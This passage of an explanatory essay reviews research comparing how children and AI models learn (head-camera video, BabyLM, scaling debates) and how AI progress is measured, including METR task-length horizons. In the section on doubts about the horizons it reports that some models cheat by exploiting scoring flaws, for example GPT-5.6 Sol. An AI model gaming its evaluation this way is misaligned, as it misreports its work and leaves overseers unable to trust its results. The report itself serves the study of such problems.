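They then trained two kinds of vision-language model on similar amounts of BabyView and captioned photographs. The test asked each model to match words and short sentences to pictures, using words from its own training data, and guessing would score 50%. After training on BabyView, a model similar to CLIP scored 53.6%, and one that writes captions scored 50.5%. After training on captioned photographs, the same two kinds of model scored 66.5% and 61.9%. Large models trained on web data scored between 79% and 93%.

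To test whether poor matching was the cause, Lin and colleagues gave some of the photographs the wrong captions:

| Share of captions shuffled | CLIP-like model (%) | Caption-writing model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 25% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| 50% | 64.6 | 55.3 |
| 75% | 61.2 | 50.9 |
| All | 48.8 | 49.4 |

The experiment shows that mismatched captions harm learning, but even with three-quarters of the captions shuffled, the CLIP-like model did much better than after training on BabyView. Either an even smaller share of BabyView's utterances match what is in view, or something else about the recordings also makes learning difficult. The utterances average five words, compared with ten in the captions, and head-camera video is often blurred or shows only part of an object.

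Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BabyVLM-V2*, tried to reduce the mismatch between speech and picture before training. They took the parts of SAYCam's 478 hours that contain speech and used CLIP and a similar model for video to discard utterances that didn't fit the picture, which left 138 hours of clips. They trained a model with about 1.4 billion weights from scratch on this material, then trained it further on practice examples for most of the ten tasks in their test. The tasks are adapted from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of American tests for children up to three and a half.

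This model averaged 63.9% according to the published table, although the text gives 55.2%. Guessing would score 31.8%, while GPT-5 scored 87.6% and adults 93.0%. The model's scores varied widely by task. It scored 99.7% at choosing which of two simple pictures contained more objects and 96.4% at matching objects that face the same way, but only 32.4% at picking which of four pictures showed a named object or action, where guessing would give 25%. It was near chance on two tasks without practice examples. Its overall score fell to 41.1% on pictures from cameras that adults had worn.

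Replacing the parents' speech with captions written by GPT-4o raised the overall score by only 1.5 points, and the naming score from 32.4% to 34.3%. These captions described what was in view, so a poor match between speech and picture can't be the only obstacle. Perhaps three homes do not contain enough variety, or the practice examples had more influence than the recordings. The speech that remained after filtering may also have matched the picture fairly well already. And because the filter was trained on web images, the model benefited indirectly from much more experience than an infant has. An earlier version of the project, described in *BabyVLM* (Wang, Chandra and colleagues, 2025), did better when trained on existing images whose captions had been rewritten in the style of speech to children.

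These weak results are compatible with the higher score Vong and colleagues reported. Their best result came from common words and pictures of the same child's surroundings. On unfamiliar photographs, their network was also only slightly better than chance.

The recordings are also a small part of what a child experiences. Infants begin to look at some objects that their parents name at six to nine months. At 11.5 waking hours a day, they have been awake for about 2,100 hours by six months and 3,100 by nine. BabyView's 868 hours are less than half of the six-month total. The models' failure therefore doesn't prove that they need more experience than an infant to learn a first few words, but it does show that current methods learn hardly any word meaning from an amount of video that is enough for learning to judge motion and depth.

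Infants have clues besides a parent's gaze or pointing finger. They can remember what was in view a moment earlier and notice what happens when they pick something up. Lin and colleagues hope that models that can use such clues will learn more from the same recordings. They have opened a competition that allows training only on BabyView. *The BabyVLM Workshop* at NeurIPS 2026 also launches a competition on learning language as efficiently as infants do.

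### Learning grammar from 100 million words

These competitions are modeled on BabyLM, which has run since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence, or on at most 10 million in a smaller category. The limit is set in words because, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out, one word can produce several tokens, depending on how a model divides its text.

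According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the standard 100 million words include 29 million from transcribed speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia. The rest is conversation between adults. The amount is realistic, but less than a third of the text is the kind of language small children hear from their parents, and none of it comes with the sounds or sights of the original situation.

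BLiMP, the main test of grammar, compares the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences, as Hu and colleagues did with the GPT-3 models. In the first competition, the winning model, ELC-BERT, scored about 85%, while the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, trained on two trillion tokens, scored about 84%. On a set of tasks that also require knowledge and reasoning, Llama 2 scored 84% and ELC-BERT 78%. At least on pairs like these, most of a large model's training text adds little to its accuracy on grammar.

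The best methods have mostly changed what the model predicts. Besides predicting the next word, a model can learn to restore hidden words from the words on both sides. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, does both, so it gets more kinds of practice from the same text. It may have to predict "cat" from "The dog chased the", and at another time restore "chased" in "The dog … the cat". The 2025 winner for language tasks in the 10-million-word category, named in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), changes which words it hides as training proceeds.

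Charpentier and colleagues found that new training objectives and model designs were more effective than an approach popular among entrants, which imitates childhood by starting with easy text and moving to harder text. The 2025 winners included a diffusion model, which restores a heavily masked text in several steps, and a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each word.

The 2025 round also let small models learn from the feedback of a larger one, somewhat as children learn from adults who correct them. This produced good models, but scores were generally higher in the main category, which had no such feedback. The larger model could have up to eight billion weights and had trained on far more text than any child hears, so some of what it had learned could reach the smaller one through its feedback. Models trained on both text and images did poorly, and in 2024 none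 of them beat the organisers' own example models.

Models also train on the same text repeatedly, whereas few children hear the same conversation ten times. Models in the 2024 round did better with more passes through the text, so the organisers now allow no more than ten. A model in the main category can still read a billion words in total, counting repeats.

Large models, like children, can take on a new task from a description or a few examples, which researchers put in the prompt. This did not work reliably when Charpentier and colleagues tried it with small models trained under BabyLM's limits, so they had to train the models on each language-understanding task separately. They cite earlier research that found the internal mechanism for this kind of learning forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. By comparison, a five-year-old who has heard 35 million words can follow the rules of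 a new game after a short explanation.

The fourth round, in 2026, added a category for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The main categories now allow feedback from larger models and paired images, so their scores may reflect more than the 100 million words. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best score on paired sentences in any of these three languages by early May was 80.75%, on the English BLiMP in the main 100-million-word category. The paper's own model, trained on 100 million words of French, scored 85.97% on a similar test of Quebec French. Models thus seem able to learn grammar from this much text in more than one language, although scores on different tests can't show which language is easier.

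### Did evolution do some of the learning?

Comparisons that start at birth leave out hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Huber and colleagues suggest that people may recognise distorted objects with relatively little experience because they are born with useful assumptions, such as how objects behave. The brain scans of two-month-olds already showed differences between categories, which is compatible with this suggestion, but those infants had had two months to learn.

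There is a limit to what evolution can pass on. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = about 780 million bytes

A model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 20 times as much space as the human genome, and only part of the genome concerns the brain. The genome can't contain a large collection of remembered objects, but it has ample room for a good design and a good method of learning. Aw and colleagues interpret their network in this way. Its design and the procedures for getting answers from it are fixed, while everything it represents about particular scenes comes from the recordings.

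Networks also benefit from a long search, in which researchers have spent decades discarding designs that learned badly, often after testing them on enormous amounts of data. Anyone who counts evolution as part of a child's experience should also count this search as part of a network's. Evolution helps explain why children need so little experience, but it doesn't change how much a child needs after birth or how much a network needs once training starts.

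### Does it matter that children choose what to look at?

A child can seek out information, for example by opening a box to see what is inside, whereas a network normally receives whatever pictures its developers supply. People tend to look where they will learn most. They also touch what they see, and in one simulation that Huber and colleagues cite, a network trained on touch as well as vision represented objects more consistently from different angles. Huber and colleagues also raise the possibility that the brain makes extra training examples from memories during dreams. If so, counting only the images a child sees while awake understates the child's training.

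Head-camera experiments provide a partial test, because their networks learn from video shaped by a child's choices, such as turning towards a toy. Those choices alone don't make the video easy to learn from. For most methods, it is worse training material than an equal amount of ordinary video or photographs. When Aw and colleagues retrained Meta's V-JEPA 2 on BabyView instead of its usual videos, its ability to predict activity in the brain's higher visual areas fell by 10.4%, compared with a fall of about 2% for their own network.

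But a fair test would let the network decide where to look next, which a fixed recording can't allow. The child chose what to look at based on what the child didn't yet know, and a network trained on the recording may need to see something else. A less important limitation is that the camera records where the head points, not exactly where the eyes look.

### Are the models learning more than a child?

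Qwen3's 27 trillion words cover medicine, law, computer code and over a hundred languages, which is more than any child or adult knows. Dividing that total by the number of words a child has heard therefore exaggerates how much more data the model needs to learn what the child can do.

It is more informative to pick one skill and find the smallest amount of experience that produces it. Training on 100 million words was enough to match Llama 2 on BLiMP. That is three to ten times what a five-year-old has heard, not counting repeated passes, and far less than 770,000 times. But BLiMP includes grammar that many five-year-olds haven't mastered. It also tests only a preference between two written sentences, while a child has to recognise words in a stream of sound and produce sentences too. The amount of experience needed to learn a five-year-old's grammar could therefore be higher or lower.

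No one has yet measured how much experience a network needs to connect words to things. The models trained on BabyView barely beat guessing, and the large models that succeed had so much training that we can't tell from their scores how much of it was necessary. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model on steadily larger amounts of head-camera video until it could name objects in unfamiliar homes. With BabyView at its present size, they would run out of video before matching the number of hours a six-month-old has been awake.

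## Is more scale enough, or is a different way of learning needed?

Large models make up for slow learning with enormous amounts of data and computing power. Some researchers expect this to keep working. Others believe a machine needs to start with built-in ideas about objects and causes, learn from video and its own actions, or keep learning after its release. Each position leads to testable predictions, and at least one of these predictions has already failed.

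### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress later levels off because such programs make poor use of extra computing power. The breakthrough then comes from search and learning, two general methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, and Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or cylinders. Deep networks with little built-in structure beyond convolution later replaced them.

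If Sutton is right, a general method will eventually overtake any system that depends on its designers' theory of the task. The results on noisy photographs fit this, since SWAG, the network with the most training pictures, beat adults without any special theory of noise. But Sutton gives no date, so his supporters can call any defeat of a general method temporary. Extra computing power also can't replace pictures or words that nobody has collected.

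Many people cite Sutton's essay in support of larger language models, but he expects something else to overtake them. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the investor Sequoia Capital, he calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they scale well with computing power but depend on a finite supply of text written by people. He wants systems that act and learn from the results. In July 2026 he left his previous company to found Oak Lab with Javed, his former student. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient".

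In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that a language model already gets some answers right, so training can reward those answers and build on them. Sutton responds that people who start from human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to more scalable methods. So far the evidence favours Patel. Alibaba and Moonshot attribute much of their recent models' progress to reinforcement learning, and both started from models trained on human text and images.

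### Built-in ideas about objects, causes and symbols

In the 2017 paper *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Brenden Lake and three colleagues argued that people learn quickly because they look for causes and not only for patterns. Children have early ideas about objects and other minds, combine familiar parts into new wholes, and use what they have learned to learn faster. In one of the paper's examples, a network played the video game Frostbite for the equivalent of 38 days and still did much worse than people who had practised for about two hours. On this view, networks without these early ideas and abilities will keep needing far more examples than people do and will fail when a familiar task changes slightly.

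The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes an experiment from 1997 that shows what can go wrong. He trained small networks to copy a number, coded in binary digits. The number 7, for example, turned on the input units for 4, 2 and 1. The training numbers were all even, so the unit for 1 was always off. A weight's gradient is the error signal from the unit above multiplied by the weight's input, which gives

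new weight = old weight − step size × error signal × 0 = old weight

The networks therefore learned nothing about that input and learned to leave the output unit for 1 off. They could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but when given 15, they produced 14 (8 + 4 + 2). A person who understands "copy the input" can apply it to any number. Marcus also reports that seven-month-olds picked up an abstract, language-like rule in two minutes and applied it to new words. He concludes that, alongside deep learning, machines need symbols, which stand for things and follow rules that work for every case.

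The best reply is that networks can acquire such abilities through training. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages. Given a few examples, it then interpreted new combinations of made-up words about as well as people did, without built-in rules for combining them. But it needed a lot of training on similar problems, so the result supports Lake's earlier point about learning to learn more than the idea that structure is unnecessary.

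### What happened to Marcus's predictions

In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten limits, including its need for large amounts of data and its inability to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can immediately say who has one. Current language models can easily do this too. Marcus also cited an experiment in which adding a distracting sentence to a text lowered the average accuracy of 16 reading systems from 75% to 36%. Models now answer difficult questions about who did what to whom better than adults do, so the results from those older systems are weak evidence about current ones.

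Marcus repeated the warning in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. He suggested that scaling might already be reaching its limits in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. As evidence, he cited a contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a program using hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He also cited GPT-3, which wrote "You are now dead" to continue a story in which someone mixes a little grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it.

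If "a wall" meant that progress would soon stop, the prediction failed. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. This claim is harder to test because developers have added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools as well as enlarging their models and training sets. Reinforcement learning fits Sutton's lesson, since it is a general method that uses more computing power. But a model that solves a maze by writing Python combines a network with a program that manipulates symbols, which is close to the hybrid Marcus recommends. His opponents can answer that the network learned to write the program without being given a theory of mazes.

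The blogger Scott Alexander describes a more specific test in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. He bet a reader in June 2022 that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Each scene counted if one of ten pictures was right in every detail. The best generator got none right at the time of the bet, two in January 2024 and all five in June 2025.

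Marcus, who had not taken part in the bet, accepted the result but did not agree that the problem was solved. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he points out that developers can train a model on publicly discussed prompts. He asked the same generator for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander also found a complicated prompt that the generator got wrong, but he compares the failure to a person forgetting part of a long instruction and expects planning to fix it.

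Marcus also mentioned poor scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a new rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, but later models have scored far higher. The failures critics publish tend to disappear, but critics can still find new ones. Counting failures therefore won't settle the dispute, but measuring how long a person takes to find one could. Marcus says he found half a dozen in less than an hour in 2025, and agrees that finding them will be much harder once machines have general intelligence.

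The Next Web (2022) also lists several of his longer-term predictions about what AI would be unable to do in 2029, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and converting any mathematical proof into a computer-checkable form. The last two predictions look the most likely to fail, because models now write much longer programs and many computer-checked proofs. People could still dispute whether the code is reliably free of bugs and whether models can convert any proof.

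### Learning a category from a few examples

An early test of whether built-in structure helps with learning from very few examples used handwritten characters. In 2015 Lake and two colleagues showed people one character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find another copy of it among 20. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and a convolutional network 13.5%. A program that represented each character as a sequence of pen strokes was wrong only 3.3% of the time. This program learned very efficiently, but its designers had built in knowledge of how people write.

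*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared children directly with a network. Over a video call, 24 children aged 5 to 7 were taught six made-up categories, such as "modis". For each category, the child saw six pairs of creatures for six seconds each. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six pairs, for example by saying that both creatures were modis or that only one was. For any unlabelled pairs, the experimenter said "Look at these!" The child then had to pick out the modis from 12 new pictures, six of which showed modis.

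Size, shape or pattern defined each category. Qiu and Leong also varied how clearly the pairs showed which feature mattered. In clear pairs, two creatures from different categories differed only in that feature. In unclear pairs, they differed in other ways too, and creatures from the same category shared an irrelevant colour. The network was ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. It trained on labelled and unlabelled pairs for 200 passes, and the researchers repeated the experiment from 20 random starting points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

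| Defining feature and type of pair | Children, 1 labelled pair | Network, 1 labelled pair | Children, 6 labelled pairs | Network, 6 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, clear | 69 | 91 | 100 | 90 |
| Size, unclear | 56 | 100 | 48 | 100 |
| Shape, clear | 100 | 53 | 96 | 80 |
| Shape, unclear | 79 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Pattern, clear | 100 | 68 | 100 | 90 |
| Pattern, unclear | 81 | 72 | 82 | 93 |
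| Average of the six rows | 81 | 74 | 86 | 86 |

Children were much better at learning shapes, and the network was much better at learning sizes. Unclear pairs made it harder for children to learn sizes and patterns but had less effect on how well they learned shapes. Extra labels generally helped the network but did not reliably help the children. The shape results fit the shape bias that children showed when shape and texture conflicted. A preference for shape speeds up learning when shape defines the category, but it doesn't help when size does.

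The scores are not fully comparable. The children's score counts only how many of the six modis they found, so a child who picked all 12 pictures would have scored 100%. The network's score also counts mistakes on the other six. The network had an advantage during training, because the software indicated whether the creatures in each unlabelled pair belonged to the same category. If the children were divided evenly among the conditions, each of their figures in the first six rows comes from only about eight children. The large differences for size and shape are therefore more informative than the averages.

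Qiu and Leong also cite earlier research in which simple networks acquired a shape bias from three or four examples and then learned more efficiently. A learner may therefore need a preference for shape to learn new object names quickly, but it may not have to be born with that preference.

### Why both camps can cite the same result

With six labelled pairs, the children and the network both averaged about 86% accuracy. Someone who believes in general methods can say that a standard network matched the children. Someone who emphasises how efficiently children learn can reply that the network went through its training pictures 200 times, while the children saw each pair for six seconds. Both are correct, because the first is about accuracy and the second is about the experience needed to reach it.

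SWAG beat adults on noisy pictures, but it trained on far more images than a child sees. A higher score can't refute the claim that children learn from less data unless researchers also limit the model's training data. Large models could still succeed even if children do need less data.

Scale can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. Orhan's estimate of the video a network would need to match human object recognition fell sharply once he allowed for larger networks and sharper images. A large model that has already learned a great deal may also need only a few examples of a new task, as an older child does. The two might then need the same number of new examples, even though the total number each had seen was very different.

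Efficient learning matters most where data is scarce. A developer with billions of photographs can use an inefficient learner. But a household robot might have to learn to open one family's stiff cupboard door from a few attempts, and no large collection of photographs contains that door.

### Learning to predict what actions will do

LeCun's answer is to train models on video and action so that they learn how the world works. Text leaves out much of what people know about moving and handling things. Like V-JEPA, the model would predict a simplified description of the scene and not every pixel. If the predictor also takes an intended action as input, a machine can compare plans before it acts. It can score a plan as

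score = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward it predicts at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose a robot wants a cup that stands behind a vase, with γ set at 0.9. Reaching straight for the cup would break the vase, for a reward of −5, and then earn 10, which gives −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. Going round the vase takes two steps with no reward before it earns 10, which gives 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The robot can choose the better plan without breaking a vase to find out.

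Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, cite DeepMind's MuZero as evidence that a system can learn its own model and plan with it. MuZero did this for Go and for video games. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he could think of no system that does this, and Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the system has discovered for itself. MuZero is a reason to prefer Javed's version, because it is a counterexample to Sutton's broader claim.

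If LeCun is right, models trained on video and action should predict physical events better than models trained mainly on text. So far the evidence is mixed. Networks trained on children's head-camera video learned to judge motion and depth, but V-JEPA 2 lost track of a hidden ball and did only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on IntPhys 2. If a general vision-language model reached human accuracy on such tests first, it would be hard to argue that developers need to start from video and action.

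### Learning after release

Dupoux and colleagues argue more broadly that current systems can't organise their own learning. Engineers collect the data, choose the training method and check the results. After release, the model learns "essentially nothing". A larger training set won't solve this, because the world always contains rare cases and keeps changing. A toddler with a new toy can try it at random, copy another child or listen to an adult's explanation, switching between these as needed. Infants also prefer to look at sequences that are neither too simple nor too complicated, which gives them suitable material to learn from.

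Dupoux and colleagues argue that AI systems lack three abilities: choosing what to learn from, switching between ways of learning, and tracking how well the learning is going. They propose a design with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that connects them. The controller might make the system explore when its prediction error is large, or replay stored experiences when nothing new is happening. They suggest that a process like evolution could find the controller's fixed rules and the starting state of the other two parts. Each simulated lifetime would provide only one data point, so the search might need millions of lifetimes.

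Released models can use new information in a prompt or in their own notes, which could be called a limited form of learning. Sutton and Javed argue that because the weights stay fixed, the model can't form new concepts as it did in training. Javed accepts that two models from the coding company Cursor are partial exceptions, since the company updates their weights with data from many users. But these updates don't let one person teach their own copy something specific.

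Updating a model after every example is difficult because a change that helps with the new case can damage what the network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own step size:

new weight = old weight − its own step size × its gradient

Sutton would give each weight its own step size. If two weights both have a gradient of 2, one with a step size of 0.0001 moves by 0.0002 and one with a step size of 0.1 moves by 0.2. The network would have to learn which weights to protect with small step sizes. Sutton would also continually add units with random weights so that the network can keep forming new features. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed haven't yet shown this in a system as capable as today's leading models.

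### What to expect by the end of 2028

Marcus has given a date for his prediction about easy counterexamples. Sutton hopes to have much better methods for learning after release within "the next couple years". Dupoux and colleagues believe fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away. Most of the other entries in the table are inferences from each position.

| Position | Robustness | New puzzles | Learning after release |
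|---|---|---|---|
| More scale | Larger training sets close the remaining gaps, such as recognising strongly displaced outlines | Models solve most new tests within a year or two, using the same general methods | Prompts, notes and regular retraining are enough for most purposes |
| Sutton | Models remain unreliable in situations that their training did not cover | Progress slows where human examples run out | New methods let models update their weights without forgetting |
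| Lake and Marcus | Unusual combinations of familiar parts still cause errors | People can still easily find simple failures at the end of 2027 | Models learn new rules unreliably without explicit structure |
| LeCun | Models trained on video and action cope better with moving scenes | Models trained mainly on text remain weak at predicting physical events | Robots that plan with learned models need fewer attempts |
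| Dupoux and colleagues | Accuracy drops when conditions change after release | Engineers still have to retrain models for unfamiliar kinds of task | Models adapt in narrow ways but can't direct their own learning |

Scores on BabyVision and ARC-AGI-2 have risen rapidly, so the scale position's prediction about new puzzles is the best supported entry in the table, though some of the rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. There is much less evidence about learning after release. Dupoux and colleagues suggest counting how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game. If a model with fixed weights learned unfamiliar games in as few attempts as a child, the case for changing weights after release would be much weaker. If it needed many more attempts than a child, and a model that could update its weights did not, Sutton would have the evidence he currently lacks.

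## How fast have models been improving?

How quickly models improve will partly determine which of these positions looks right in 2028. Researchers measure progress by test scores, by the length of the tasks models can finish, and by the computing power or money a given result requires. Most of these measures improve several-fold a year, but the rates vary widely, and the best-documented ones come from software and text, not vision.

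### From percentages to odds

A model that improves from 50% to 51% on a test has hardly changed. One that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its errors, and one that improves from 1% to 2% solves twice as many questions. All three have gained one percentage point, so percentages hide the rate of change near 0% and 100%. Odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, make it visible. If p is the share of right answers, then

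odds = p / (1 − p)

The step from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds by 1.04, while each of the other two steps roughly doubles them.

In the simplest version of Tan and colleagues' method for estimating children's abilities, the odds of a right answer are e^(θ−δ), where θ is ability and δ is the question's difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount every month, the odds grow exponentially. The table shows a hypothetical model whose odds double every four months.

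| Month | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 10.2 | 41 |
| Score (%) | 1 | 4 | 14 | 39 | 72 | 91 | 98 |

Someone who followed only the percentages would see almost nothing for eight months, then a breakthrough, then a plateau, although the pace never changed.

On BabyVision, the score of Alibaba's best model without code rose from 22.2% (Qwen3-VL) to 43.3% (Qwen3.5) in the roughly five months between the two releases. The odds of a correct answer rose 2.7-fold, from 0.29 to 0.76. The increase for the leading models is less certain because Claude Fable 5 could run code and Gemini 3 Pro could not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, dates Gemini's release to 18 November 2025 and Fable's to 9 June 2026. Gemini scored 49.7% (odds of 0.99) and Fable scored 90.5% (odds of 9.5), nearly a tenfold increase in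 the odds in under seven months. Code added 2 to 23 points on other visual tests, and subtracting that from Fable's score leaves a two- to eightfold increase. Using the 82.0% listed for Qwen3.8 Max would avoid this problem, but that figure is second-hand.

Even a fair comparison of two models would not establish a trend. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, 12 days before Fable 5. Moonshot tested both on BabyVision with Python, and the odds were 4.3 for Opus and 9.5 for Fable. If odds grew 2.2-fold every 12 days, they would grow more than a billion-fold in a year, so most of the difference must come from the choice of model rather than 12 days of progress. Two models from different developers can also differ in size, how long they reason and how much they were trained on similar puzzles. Researchers need to test many models in the same way over several years to find a trend.

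Odds also have limits. On a test with two options, random guessing gives odds of 1, so scores need correcting for chance before they are converted to odds. And if 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores only 98%, which limits its odds to 49.

### The length of tasks a model can finish

The longest consistent series of measurements comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed describing a model by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

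METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the length of the task. In terms of odds, the curve is

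odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The odds of success are 1 when t equals h, and the 80% horizon is the task length at which they are 4. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
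|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

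Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then predicts that it will succeed on 91% of one-hour tasks and 34% of 40-hour tasks. The two horizons don't always rise together. Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people whose times METR uses are new to each task, so a two-hour task may take less time for someone who already knows the project. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third, and solved the rest some of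 the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January with 228 tasks, found that growth has sped up since 2019. Time horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, or about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold growth a year. Part of the recent acceleration came from a change of tasks. The earlier tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, which the new ones shortened by lowering the estimates for GPT-4 and raising the one for GPT-5. A later correction left the doubling time since 2023 almost unchanged, at about 129 days.

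Individual models fit this rate. The first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Mythos Preview's horizon of 17.4 hours is about 300 times as long. That is just over eight doublings in 37 months, or one every four and a half months.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, recounts the forecast she made in January 2026 for the end of the year. Her best guess was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought this too cautious. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working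 week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is at the upper end of Cotra's range. But the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks than before, so its figures may not be directly comparable with those in the table.

### Doubts about the horizons

METR's earlier set had few tasks long enough to test the newest models. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

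Some models also cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR could not give a dependable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Metavert lists a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. According to the same page, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

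The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would double, but the time between doublings would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This estimate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the analysis could not check.

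The statistician William Fithian questions whether equal proportional increases in task length, measured in human time, are equally hard for models to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), he found that tasks barely get harder for models as the time humans need rises from about two minutes to 30. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may have made growth in those years look faster than it was.

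It can't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of an hour. Less than 14 months later, Mythos Preview's was 17.4 hours. That is about four doublings, or one every 100 days. Even at the low end of Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 hours, the doubling time would be about 130 days.

A more serious doubt is whether the pace carries over to ordinary work, since METR's original tasks are self-contained and software can check the results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart, not with METR's measurements. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the rate of growth, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly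 between June and October than the extrapolations did. That is evidence about the rate as well as the level, though it covers only four months at one company.

In its November update, METR also found that models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check an answer, so fast progress on checkable tasks is a poor guide to progress on tasks that need judgement.

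### Is progress getting faster?

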